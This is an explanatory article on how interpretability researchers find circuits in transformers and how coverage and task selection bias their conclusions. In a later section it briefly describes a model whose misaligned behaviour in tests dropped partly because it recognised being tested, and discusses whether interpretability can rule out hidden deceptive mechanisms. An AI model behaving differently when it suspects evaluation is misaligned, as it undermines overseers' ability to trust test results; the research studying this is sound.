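# Coverage and selection bias in circuit discovery

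## What is a circuit, and what can it cover?

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to work out how trained neural networks compute their outputs by examining their internals. Researchers usually explain a network in terms of circuits. A circuit is a subset of the network's components, with the connections between them, that researchers say carries out one behaviour. They have described circuits for tasks such as copying a repeated sequence, comparing two years and making a verb agree with its subject. Each description covers a small part of what one network does. Researchers did not choose these parts at random, so the parts may not be representative of the rest. How representative they are depends on how researchers find circuits and what they count as explained.

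### A transformer as a graph

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At each token position it keeps a vector, the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token and its place in the text. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and an MLP block, a small feed-forward network that transforms the information at a single position. Each head and MLP block reads the stream and adds the result of its computation back to it. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit relative to the others, the higher its predicted probability.

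Because components add to the stream and never overwrite it, the input to any component is the original encoding plus the outputs of all earlier components. Researchers can therefore draw the network as a graph in which every component is a node and an edge runs from each node to every later node that reads its output. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks across 12 layers. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in it. The number is so large because each head takes three inputs (its query, key and value), and each input has its own edge from every earlier component.

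A circuit is a subgraph of this graph. Researchers choose how fine to make the graph. Its nodes can be heads and MLP blocks, single neurons, or learned features, and researchers can split any of these further by token position.

### Ablation, patching and attribution

One of the most studied circuits handles indirect object identification, or IOI. In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the expected next word is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how GPT-2 small gets this right. They measured its performance by logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. The average difference over 100,000 such prompts was 3.56. The correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time, and its average probability was 49%.

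Ablation tests whether a head matters to the task by replacing its output and measuring how the score changes. The replacement can be zero, an average, or the head's output on another input. Zero is the crudest choice because later components may rely on a head's typical output as a constant, so removing it can do damage unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy, so they used averages over sentences built on the same template but with three unrelated names. A head ablated this way no longer carries information about which name occurred twice, but it still carries whatever is constant across the template, such as the fact that a name belongs in the gap.

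Patching is the more controlled version, and it requires two prompts. For IOI, the second, corrupted prompt might replace the second "John" with "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely as answers. The experimenter runs the model on both prompts, stores the components' outputs, then runs it a third time with one output swapped. In noising, the third run uses the normal prompt with an output from the corrupted one. If the preference for "Mary" collapses, it depended on that output. In denoising, the third run uses the corrupted prompt with an output from the normal one. If the preference for "Mary" returns, that output was enough to restore it.

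Noising and denoising can find different components. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain why with a toy circuit in which components A and B feed a component C. C may need both inputs or only one, and real transformers contain both arrangements. If C needs both, noising either one breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both, while denoising A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one, denoising finds both, while noising A alone does nothing because B is still intact. An experimenter who patches single components in only one direction can therefore miss both A and B.

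Patching also finds only what differs between the two prompts. If one prompt begins "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and the other "Joe Biden is the leader of", patching finds components that process the person's identity. It misses components that make the model predict a country name in either case, however much they contribute to the output.

Testing 32,491 edges one at a time is slow, and larger models have far more. An attribution score estimates the result of each test from gradients. Write z for the sending component's output on the normal prompt, z′ for its output on the corrupted prompt, and g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the receiving component's input. The score of the edge is then

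(z′ − z) · g

which is a straight-line guess at how much the loss would change if one made the swap. Two forward passes and one backward pass yield the scores of all the edges at once. The guess goes wrong where the loss is curved. If it happens to be flat at z, the gradient is close to zero and so is the score, even if the full swap would change the answer. Hanna and colleagues reduce this error by averaging the gradient over several inputs (five, in their experiments) that blend the corrupted prompt into the normal one.

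### A circuit search, step by step

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, described a common procedure that earlier papers had used to find circuits. Researchers notice something the model does, write a set of prompts that bring it out, and choose a metric. For IOI, Wang and colleagues filled 15 sentence templates from a list of 100 English first names and hand-made lists of places and objects, and used logit difference as the metric. Next, researchers decide how detailed the graph should be. Wang and colleagues used attention heads at particular token positions as the nodes. Researchers then run a long series of patching experiments to try to remove every component and connection that the behaviour can do without.

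Wang and colleagues did this last part by hand, working backwards from the output. They first looked for heads that affect the logits directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. They used path patching, which changes what one component sends to another while holding the other heads fixed, to separate the effect along one route from effects along others.

Conmy and colleagues automated the pruning with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output, node by node. For each incoming edge, it replaces the edge's value with the value from the corrupted prompt and measures how much further the model's predictions move from the original ones. If the extra movement is below a user-set threshold, ACDC deletes the edge. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges on a task in which GPT-2 small must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a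 later year, and earlier manual work had found all 68. An alternative that takes less computation is to give every edge an attribution score and keep the top n.

The search produces only a list of parts. Researchers still have to work out what each part does, test their guesses with further experiments, and check how well the finished circuit reproduces the model's behavior.

### The IOI circuit

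For IOI the search ended with 26 heads, which Wang and colleagues sorted into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Record, at the token after the first "John", that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Look back from the second "John" to the first and signal a repeat |
| Induction heads | 4 | Signal the same repeat by another route, using the record left by the previous token heads |
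| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the repeat signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Attend to the same name and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over the copying if an experimenter ablates the name movers |

Together, the heads find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. The mechanism is unusually easy to understand, but it has two oddities. Two of the heads make the correct answer less likely. Eight others contribute little until another component is removed. This is an example of self-repair, the tendency of later components to compensate for the loss of an earlier one.

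Wang and colleagues give the circuit's size as 1.1% of the model's head-and-position pairs. This is correct, but it makes the circuit sound smaller than it is, because most of its heads are counted at only one or two positions in a sentence. The circuit includes 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%.

### Scoring a circuit

Faithfulness is the main test of a finished circuit. One ablates everything outside it, runs the prompts again and asks how much of the behaviour is left. Scores on different tasks come in different units, so researchers usually normalise:

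faithfulness = (circuit score − empty-circuit score) / (full-model score − empty-circuit score)

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, defines the empty circuit as the model with all components ablated. Subtracting the empty circuit's score keeps a candidate circuit from getting credit for performance that remains without any components. If the full model has an average logit difference of 4 on some task, the empty circuit scores 1, and a candidate circuit scores 3.4, the candidate's faithfulness is (3.4 − 1) / (4 − 1), or 0.8. Without the subtraction, it would be 3.4 / 4, or 0.85.

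The IOI circuit scores 3.10, and the full model scores 3.56. Wang and colleagues report the ratio of these scores, 87%, without subtracting a baseline. This ratio equals the normalised figure only if the empty circuit scores zero.

Faithfulness can exceed 1. If the network contains parts that push against the correct answer and the circuit leaves them out, the circuit will score higher than the full model. If the candidate in the example had omitted such a part and scored 4.6, its faithfulness would be 3.6 / 3, or 1.2. Without its two negative name movers, the IOI circuit has a logit difference of 4.07, about 114% of the full model's. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a much higher faithfulness, 3.48, for a circuit that handles one type of temporarily ambiguous sentence.

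A score of 1.2 is therefore no better than 0.8, and may well mean that half the mechanism is missing. Heimersheim and Nanda describe how a circuit with half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones can appear to recover the model's full performance. *Query Circuits* (2025) proposes a score between 0 and 1 that penalises a circuit for differing from the full model in either direction. The circuits at 3.4 and 4.6 both get 0.8 on this score, since each misses the full model by 0.6. The score cannot detect the case Heimersheim and Nanda describe, because the effects of the omitted components cancel out and the circuit's performance matches the full model's.

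Two further criteria deal with what the circuit contains. A circuit is complete if it includes everything the model uses for the task, including spare and suppressing parts. Researchers test this by knocking out the same parts in the circuit and in the full model and comparing the scores. A circuit is minimal if every part in it is needed. Where several parts do the same job, removing one may change little, so Wang and colleagues test whether removing a head matters once some others have been removed. With two of the three duplicate token heads removed, the circuit's logit difference is 1.05, and removing the third lowers it to 0.60. All 26 heads pass this test, though for some the effect is as small as 1% of the original logit difference. Passing does not show that the circuit is the smallest possible, and Heimersheim and Nanda note that circuit papers typically don't claim that it is.

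### Three kinds of coverage

The 87% figure measures task coverage, the share of the model's behaviour on one defined task that a circuit explains. Readers can easily mistake it for a broader measure.

The task is a single contrast between two names at the last position of sentences from 15 templates. Any component that raises "Mary" and "John" equally cancels out of the logit difference, so the logit difference doesn't measure whatever makes the model expect a name at all. Heads outside the circuit still supply their average output for the template, which includes grammatical information. Wang and colleagues restricted the study to attention heads, so they left the MLP blocks intact when testing the circuit. When they knocked out all the MLP blocks after the first layer, the logit difference fell from 3.56 to −1.1, which means the model now scored the wrong name higher. The 87% figure is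 an average over prompts, which can hide failures on particular inputs.

Model coverage is the share of the model's behaviour over its whole input distribution that all known circuits explain. Nobody knows how often IOI problems occur in ordinary text, but if one token in a thousand completed an IOI sentence, which is surely an overestimate, a circuit that explained 87% of the model's behaviour on those tokens would account for less than 0.09% of its predictions. Raising task coverage to 100% would bring that to 0.1%. Task coverage measures how well a circuit explains its task, but the circuit's contribution to model coverage depends almost entirely on how common the task is and how many other tasks there are.

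The two measures coincide in networks that have only one task. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues pointed to small models where researchers had already reverse-engineered the behaviour on every input in the training distribution. They called doing the same for language models "currently intractable" and gave this as their reason for working on individual tasks. More generally, Heimersheim and Nanda say that a patching experiment supports no claim about the model's behaviour on prompts outside the experiment.

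A fair objection to all this is that circuits share parts. If the heads in the IOI circuit do the same work elsewhere, then explaining them on 15 templates explains something about a lot of other text. Wang and colleagues hoped for this, and compared narrow, detailed case studies to model organisms in biology. They also had some evidence for it. On sequences of random tokens repeated twice, with no names or grammar to use, two of the induction heads still matched the current token to its earlier occurrence and copied the token that had followed it. Most of the name movers, including the backups, also contributed to predicting the next token of the repeat.

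Component coverage is the share of one component's effect, measured over ordinary text, that an explanation accounts for. The random-token result suggests that the heads do more than their names imply. What researchers learned about the heads does carry over to other inputs, but "moves the indirect object to the output" may describe only a small part of what a name mover does in a newspaper article. The 87% figure doesn't measure how large that part is, because it comes entirely from IOI sentences.

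### Where selection bias can enter

Low model coverage would matter less if the known circuits were a representative sample of the network's mechanisms. Pollsters can learn a good deal about a country from a thousand people, as long as they don't choose those people because they are easy to interview. Selection bias here is a systematic difference between the circuits that researchers find and report and the mechanisms the network contains. It can enter at three stages of the research.

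Selection bias can enter with the choice of behaviour. Conmy and colleagues say that researchers mostly pick clearly defined behaviours because the resulting circuits are easier to interpret. Wang and colleagues chose IOI partly because it "admits an interpretable algorithm". They knew before the search that a short, readable solution existed, and unsurprisingly the circuit they found resembles one. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues call this habit "streetlight interpretability" in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review by 29 researchers. They argue that it gives a misleading impression of how hard an arbitrary task would be, and add that attempts on arbitrary circuits had gone less well.

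The search itself can add bias, even when the task wasn't chosen for its simplicity. Researchers set the threshold or the number of edges to keep. Hanna and colleagues, for example, looked for circuits that keep 1–2% of the edges and recover at least 85% of performance. Researchers also decide which components are eligible, and if they never ablate an MLP block, they cannot report one as part of the mechanism. Where a network has several routes to the same answer, the pruning rule determines which one is kept. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC repeatedly on a single copying task and got circuits with different edges that performed alike, so any one of them is a sample from a larger set.

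Reporting comes last and is the hardest to check from outside. Explaining a circuit takes many rounds of guessing and testing, but Sharkey and colleagues observe that papers rarely show those rounds and present only the final description. Readers cannot tell how many hypotheses failed, or on how many tasks the researchers found no tidy circuit and moved on. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, published the tests their circuit failed and listed the components they did not understand.

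Correcting selection bias at one of these stages does little to correct it at the others. If researchers pick the tasks by hand, even an impartial search finds circuits only for those tasks. Choosing tasks at random would help little if the search then discarded every circuit above a size limit, or if researchers published only the neat results.

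## How do researchers choose the behaviours they study?

The term "streetlight interpretability" is older than Sharkey and colleagues' review. The IOI researchers used it for their own work in 2022, in *Some lessons learned from studying indirect object identification in GPT-2 small*, a post that accompanied their paper. They wrote that they try to pick tasks they expect to succeed on, which favours behaviours that are easy to interpret. They thought IOI was probably unrepresentative of how easy interpretability is in general, and of the behaviours one might want to understand. So there is little dispute that researchers pick convenient tasks. It is harder to tell whether convenient tasks also have unusual mechanisms, and the choice of task does little harm if they don't.

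The post gives two reasons to expect algorithmic tasks to have modular mechanisms. A task with discrete steps is more likely to produce discrete components in the network. A single circuit is also more likely to account for most of the behaviour, where a vaguer task might involve a collection of circuits. The researchers suspected that most language model behaviour consists of huge numbers of correlations and rules of thumb, spread across many components. If that's right, anyone who chooses an algorithmic task has selected for a modular mechanism before running any experiments. But these were hunches from one project, and the post doesn't test them.

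### What makes a task convenient

Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation behind the IOI project, published its selection criteria in 2022 when it asked the public to suggest more tasks. Ideally, the behaviour appeared in the model's training text, a simple rule predicted the answer, and GPT-2 small already followed that rule at least roughly. Redwood preferred behaviours that a search pattern could find in the text and rules that a programmer could write as a Python function. Acronyms were a good example. After "In a statement released by the Big Government Agency (", the model continues with "BGA", and the rule is to join the first letters of the capitalised words. Redwood's other candidates included guessing someone's email address from their name and employer, and increasing citation numbers by one. IOI itself fit slightly less well, because it is hard to write a pattern that finds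 exactly the IOI sentences in ordinary text.

Redwood's preference for behaviours that occur in training text helps model coverage, since a circuit for a common behaviour adds more to it. The other two conditions limit coverage because they exclude behaviours that a 117-million-parameter model can't perform and behaviours that nobody can state a rule for.

Many published tasks suit the tools of circuit discovery. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) used the war-dates sentences on which Conmy and colleagues later ran ACDC. *Mechanistically interpreting time in GPT-2 small* (Gould, Ho and colleagues) used "If today is Monday, tomorrow is", and found that two heads could produce most of the behaviour. The prompts in tasks like these come from a template, so a given word plays the same role in every sentence and researchers can average over many prompts. The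 answer is one token, so a logit difference can score it. Changing a word or two gives a matching prompt with a different answer, which patching needs. A person can also guess the algorithm in advance, which gives researchers hypotheses to test. Summarising a report has none of these properties. There are many good summaries, no single token carries the answer, and it isn't obvious what the corrupted prompt should be.

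Choosing simple tasks limits what a network has to compute, but researchers can still be surprised by how the network does it. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. It learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

### Cherry-picking

A convenient task can be narrower than its name suggests. The indirect object identification (IOI) circuit picks out the name that occurs only once. In one prompt, Alice reminds Bob that Charlie has a birthday and that Charlie would like roller skates, and Bob then gives a pair to someone. Only Alice's name occurs once, but GPT-2 small correctly continues with "Charlie", so it must have some other way of finding the recipient. The rule can also lead the model to the wrong answer. The IOI researchers tested this by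 adding a sentence that repeated the recipient's name. In one example, David and Elizabeth are at work, the extra sentence mentions David again, and Elizabeth then gives somebody a bone. With such sentences added, the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. The researchers had successfully used the circuit to predict this failure, but the result also shows that they explained a shortcut that works on their templates, which is a smaller task than identifying indirect objects in English.

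Researchers can also be selective about which parts of a network they present. Early circuit work on image models often showed neurons with strikingly clear visualisations, connected by weights that seemed to make sense. A large network has so many neurons and weights that some groups will look purposeful by chance. Readers can't judge how impressive a group is unless they know how many others the researchers looked at. Unreported attempts at other tasks create the same problem. It resembles p-hacking, where a scientist runs many analyses and reports only the significant one.

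Redwood's criteria and the IOI post describe the kind of task the researchers were looking for, but they don't include the number of candidates the researchers started on and dropped.

A more basic objection to toy tasks is that people train neural networks for problems they can't write a program to solve. If a short Python function can do the task, nobody needed a network for it, and researchers had an unrealistic head start in working out what the network does. This objection seems right about the problems people care most about. It is less convincing as a claim about everything inside a language model, since much of the text a model predicts contains simple regularities, such as recurring names.

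### Multiple-choice questions in a 70-billion-parameter model

One way to test the streetlight criticism, that researchers study whatever is convenient, is to look at attempts to study something harder. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 80 layers and 64 attention heads in each, answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions. They needed a large model because the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions score 25% and 26% when they have to give the letter of the answer, which is about chance. The 70-billion-parameter version scores 68%.

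Lieberum and colleagues studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, and they chose their target partly because it was easier to analyse. They examined only how the model gets from the text of the right answer to its letter, not how it retrieves the relevant knowledge. They kept six topics on which Chinchilla does particularly well, assuming that this would make the circuit easier to find. They also ended each prompt with an open bracket so that the model would put its probability on the bare letter instead of dividing it among several near-identical tokens.

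With the task in this form, the standard tools worked. The researchers measured each component's direct effect, which is how much its own output adds to the correct letter's logit relative to the average for the four letters. Averaged over 128 prompts, 32 heads and 13 MLP blocks supplied 80% of the total positive direct effect, which excludes components that push against the right answer. Patching in all 45 at once recovered most of the model's performance. These components are mostly at the end of the circuit, and the researchers had only preliminary evidence about what feeds into them.

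Explaining what the components do went less well. The most interesting heads attend to the letter of the correct answer and copy it to the output. Lieberum and colleagues guessed that these heads represent "Nth item in a list". They compressed the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions with no loss of performance on ordinary questions, then changed the format to see what those dimensions encoded. Replacing the line breaks with full stops or semicolons made no significant difference. But when random letters such as O, E, B and P replaced A, B, C and D, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The mechanism therefore depends partly on position in a list in general and partly on the specific letters A to D. With the labels 1 to 4, the heads seemed not to contribute at all, but this result is harder to interpret because Chinchilla did badly in that format.

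Researchers could therefore find components in a model hundreds of times larger than GPT-2 small, but a simple description of what those components do no longer held when the labels changed.

### Factual recall

In 2023, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a series of posts called *Fact Finding*, which examined a behaviour that was harder to study. The team chose factual recall because they expected its mechanism to be spread over many neurons. They still needed a narrow task, so they gave Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The prompts covered 1,500 athletes and three sports.

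The researchers found where the recall happens. The first two attention layers combine the athlete's first name and surname at the surname. Five MLP blocks then turn the combined name into a vector from which a linear classifier can identify the sport. Later heads carry the sport to the end of the prompt. When the researchers removed nearly everything else, the five blocks gave the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

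The researchers could not explain how the five blocks get from an athlete's name to a sport. The neurons that did most to signal the sport depended on earlier neurons, so there had to be intermediate steps, rather than single neurons that recognise a full name and output the sport directly. The researchers also considered whether the first blocks scramble each name into an arbitrary code that the later blocks look up. If so, a classifier trained on the early blocks' output should do no better than chance on new athletes, but its accuracy rose steadily from block to block. That ruled out the strict version of the idea, but the researchers found looser versions very hard to prove or disprove. They stopped after six or seven months of full-time work.

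In hindsight, they didn't find this surprising. Knowing that Tim Duncan played basketball doesn't help you work out that George Brett played baseball, so the network has to store each fact separately, and there may be no shorter description of the mechanism than the list of facts. Training doesn't particularly favour storing such a list in a readable way. They also said that almost all progress on transformer circuits had concerned attention heads, although MLP blocks hold most of the parameters. On a narrow task, a few heads often matter, along with a much larger and more diffuse set of neurons.

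This is the best evidence here that convenient tasks have unusual mechanisms, but it comes from one task in one model. The five blocks have about 50,000 neurons in total, so 1,500 facts left a lot undetermined. The researchers said they couldn't rule out that another approach would work.

### Attempts since 2025

By late 2025 the same team had changed its goals. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports disappointment with the progress of ambitious reverse engineering, including the team's own work. It says that most existing techniques work poorly on the behaviours that now matter, which involve large models, long chains of thought and agents acting in complex environments. A circuit for one next-token prediction covers little of a process in which a model writes thousands of tokens, calls tools and reads the results.

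Researchers have studied behaviours of this kind because they are important, but usually without looking for a full circuit. One example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, partly because it had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations associated with being evaluated. When they subtracted this direction, the rate rose to about 8%. The result was useful, but it is little evidence of whether a circuit search would have succeeded, because the researchers didn't need one. Research on circuits themselves still relies on convenient tasks, such as the copying task that Bayat Makou and colleagues used in their 2026 experiments.

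### What failures can show

A detailed account of a failure shows where a method stopped working. For example, *Fact Finding* separates locating a computation from explaining it, and a paper that reported only the location would have looked like a success. A failure can't show that a mechanism is impossible to explain, because better tools might succeed.

Researchers also can't calculate a success rate from a few published failures without knowing how many tasks were attempted. If the literature contains ten well-explained circuits, the success rate could be 83% (from 12 attempted tasks) or 5% (from 200), and the published papers would look the same. Sharkey and colleagues say that attempts on arbitrary circuits have gone less well, but they cite only one work, from 2023. Anthropic used attribution graphs, which trace a model's computation on one prompt, and published the share of prompts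 on which they gave insight, but such figures are rare.

### Do the tasks need to be typical?

How researchers choose a behaviour matters little when they need only one example. The IOI researchers wanted evidence that interpreting larger language models "wasn't doomed", and one good example can provide that. Similarly, finding backup heads in one network establishes that networks can have them. Selection becomes a problem when people use the same example to estimate how hard the next behaviour will be to interpret.

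Benchmarks have begun to include tasks chosen because nobody had studied them, which avoids favouring tasks where an earlier search found a circuit. Some selection bias remains as long as each task must have an easily scored answer and a matching corrupted prompt. Drawing behaviours at random from ordinary text would reduce this bias further.

Google DeepMind replies that many uses of interpretability don't require representative circuits. In the Sonnet case, researchers repaired a broken test despite having a very incomplete understanding of the model. The DeepMind team recommends choosing a problem that matters, trying the simplest method first and judging the work by whether it helps. It sees reverse engineering as one of several approaches that might work. This is a good answer to the claim that low coverage makes interpretability useless, but we still don't know what the rest of the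 network contains.

### Claims of presence and claims of absence

How much coverage matters depends on the kind of claim. To show that a model represents that it is being tested, and that this affects its behaviour, researchers need to find one such representation and intervene on it. The experiment can go wrong, but researchers don't need to understand the rest of the model for it to work.

To claim that a model contains no mechanism for deceiving its users, researchers would have to know what is in the parts they haven't explained. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) asks whether one would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model before making such a claim. As a rough illustration of why the figure matters, suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model contains a dangerous mechanism. Assume the mechanism is equally likely to be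 anywhere in the model, and that the auditor would recognise it in any part that researchers have explained. Finding nothing would lower the chance only to 9.5% if researchers had explained 5% of the model, but to about 0.1% if they had explained 99%.

Selection bias makes the first figure worse. If the explained 5% consists of tidy mechanisms and the dangerous one is messy, finding nothing dangerous is hardly evidence that the network is safe. Some researchers guess that important capabilities, including deception, belong to the tidy part of a network, in which case researchers would be looking in a good place.

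A commenter on Nanda's post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could avoid the problem by running only that part and leaving out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Another agreed in principle, but estimated that existing explanations account for at most 20–50% of the small parts of models that they address. The part researchers keep could also contain behaviour they hadn't understood, for instance in the exact values of its activations.

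Many statements about circuits combine the two kinds of claim. "These heads move names in GPT-2 small" is a claim of presence, but "GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects with these heads" also implies that nothing else in the model contributes much to the task. The sentence about Charlie's roller skates is enough to refute that implication.

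## Do the search methods favour small circuits?

Whether a search can show that the components outside a circuit hardly matter depends partly on how small an effect it ignores.

Suppose two heads contribute 0.4 nats each to an answer and fifty others contribute 0.01 each, for a total of 1.3 nats. (A nat is a unit of log-probability. If one answer gains 1 nat on another, the odds in its favour are multiplied by about 2.7.) A search that drops every head with an effect below 0.05 nats returns only the two strong heads, which account for 62% of the total. Someone who sees only the finished circuit can't tell whether the missing 38% comes from fifty weak heads or from one strong component that the search overlooked.

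### How a search decides what to keep

The pruning algorithm ACDC applies its threshold to one edge at a time, so the threshold does not limit the total damage from many deletions. A search that treated the heads in the example this way would delete all fifty weak ones, since each deletion does only 0.01 nats of damage. Together the deletions do 0.5 nats of damage, ten times the threshold.

Researchers who keep a fixed share of the highest-scoring edges choose the circuit's size instead of a score threshold. Hanna and colleagues limited their search to circuits with 1–2% of the edges, so they learned how well circuits of that size perform.

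Mask learning works differently. It gives each component a number between 0 (ablated) and 1 (kept) and adjusts all the numbers together by gradient descent. Nothing in the task itself discourages keeping a component that helps slightly, so researchers usually add a penalty for size:

loss = task error + λ × (number of components kept)

If effects are additive, a learned mask keeps a component only if removing it would raise the error by more than λ, the penalty per component. Real components interact, and the mask can keep two that matter only in combination, which a test of one component at a time might miss. But the penalty is the same for every component, so a mechanism with fifty weak parts incurs 25 times the penalty of one with two strong parts.

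Another option is to add components in order of their scores until the circuit reaches a target faithfulness. This makes a long tail of weak components easier to see, because the circuit has to grow to reach the target. The table applies each rule to the example, assuming the model has 150 heads and the other 98 do nothing.

| Rule | Heads kept | Share of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Drop heads below 0.05 nats | 2 | 62% |
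| Keep the top 2% of heads | 3 | 62% |
| Penalise each head by 0.05 nats | 2 | 62% |
| Add heads until the circuit reaches 85% | 33 | 85% |
| Add heads until the circuit reaches 95% | 46 | 95% |

The model is the same in every row, so a circuit's size means little unless the researchers also give the rule that produced it.

### Scores across circuit sizes

*MIB* tries to keep the threshold from affecting comparisons between methods. Each method supplies circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that has a share k of the edges, the benchmark's two scores are

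CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve. Higher is better, and a circuit that outperforms the full model increases the score further. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so outperforming the full model makes the score worse. The best CMD score is 0.

These scores don't favour small circuits much. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, point out that circuits with 1–2% of the components get the same weight as circuits with 50–51%, by which point nearly every ranking has recovered the behaviour. A method could fail at every size up to 1% and hardly lose anything. They propose a circuit recognition score, or CRS, which deliberately gives small circuits more weight:

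CRS = Σ wⱼ · min(1, f(kⱼ)) / Σ wⱼ

The weight wⱼ is the spacing between neighbouring sizes on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 10% to 100%. At the benchmark's ten sizes, circuits with at most 1% of the components get about 39% of the weight, compared with less than 2% in CPR. The score also caps faithfulness at 1, so a circuit that overshoots scores the same as one that reaches exactly 1.

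This can change which method scores higher. On a subject-verb agreement task in Qwen3-1.7B, even the smallest circuits from one ranking recovered some of the behaviour. Circuits from another ranking recovered nothing until they included about 1% of the components, and then overshot. The second ranking scored higher on CPR (1.01 to 0.94), but the first scored higher on CRS (0.76 to 0.59).

Rewarding early recovery makes sense if the aim is to locate a behaviour in a few components, but a low score can reflect the network as well as the method. If a behaviour depended equally on every component, and their effects were additive, every ranking would have f(k) = k and would score 0.5 on CPR and 0.18 on CRS. No better method could raise either score. Comparisons between methods on the same model and task are still fair, and *MIB* describes its treatment of size as useful mainly for relative comparisons.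 But an average over tasks depends most on tasks where there is a small circuit to find, so researchers who tune a method to raise that average are tuning it for those tasks.

### A circuit with many weak heads

Some real mechanisms do have a long tail. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies how models of 3 to 4 billion parameters learn a labelling rule from examples. A prompt might list a dozen sentences, with "foo" after the pleasant ones and "bar" after the unpleasant ones, and end with an unlabelled sentence. The labels are arbitrary, so the model has to infer the rule from the prompt.

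In Qwen3-4B, which has 1,152 heads, about twenty heads in the middle layers record each sentence's class at its label. About ninety heads in the upper layers, which the researchers call readers, compare the class of the new sentence with these records and copy the matching labels. Another two dozen heads make the most recent label less likely.

A search with a high threshold would find the two heads that carry 40% of the effect of changing the new sentence's class. The reader heads would be much harder to find. The model prefers the right label by about 1.3 nats, and removing the most important reader lowers that preference by 0.09 nats. Removing twenty readers together lowers it by 0.74 nats, while removing twenty random heads from the same layers does not lower it. No head in the model directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the preference for one label over the other. Switching the new sentence's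 class changed the preference by 1.33 nats, and it took 14 heads to account for half of that change and 46 to account for 80%.

The tail is even clearer in Llama-3.2-3B. Gao and Gao removed each of the 288 heads in layers 16–27, one at a time. No removal changed the preference for the right label by more than 0.12 nats, and 271 of them changed it by 0.03 or less. A search with a threshold of 0.15 nats would have found none of these heads. But removing the 20 most helpful heads together lowered the preference by 0.56 nats, and removing the 24 that did most to suppress it raised it by 1.90. Random sets of the same sizes changed it by no more than 0.12. Only 17 heads had individual effects above 0.03, so at least 27 of these 44 heads looked negligible when tested alone.

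The weak readers apparently carry information that the strong ones lack, so a short list of strong readers may not be a fair summary. The researchers tested this in Qwen by removing 17 of the 20 main readers and amplifying the other three. On one set of prompts, the removal increased the loss by 0.89 nats. Multiplying the remaining readers' output by four reduced that increase only to 0.46 nats, and multiplying it by eight gave a worse result.

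### Seventy-nine heads or 189?

Gao and Gao also tested their circuit as a whole. They kept its heads and replaced the outputs of all the other heads, but only at the final position, where the model gives its answer. The model ran normally at all earlier positions, so the records at the labels were already in place. The experiment therefore tests how the model reads the records, while the evidence for how it writes them comes from separate patching experiments.

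The results depended heavily on the replacement values. With averages over ordinary text, the circuit did no better than a random set of heads or no heads at all, because the replacements pushed the model so far from its usual state that none of these worked. The researchers therefore used values from similar prompts with the same pair of labels. An earlier version mistakenly mixed prompts with different label pairs, which could change the results by up to a nat.

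With the corrected values, a circuit of 79 heads reportedly kept about 60% of the preference for the right label. If the empty circuit is defined as keeping no heads, the reported figures give a faithfulness of 0.59 for labels such as "foo" and 0.51 for rarer made-up words. Random sets of about as many heads from the same layers score close to zero.

They then added 110 heads that they had found on other prompts, where the labels were meaningful words such as "animal" and "food". The resulting circuit of 189 heads has a faithfulness of about 2.3 on both kinds of made-up label. Tested one at a time on prompts with "foo" and "bar", the extra heads barely matter. Together they raise the preference for the right label by 1.17 nats, an average of about 0.01 each, which is the size of the weak heads in the example at the start of this section. (The average is only a rough guide, since the effects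 of heads don't simply add up.)

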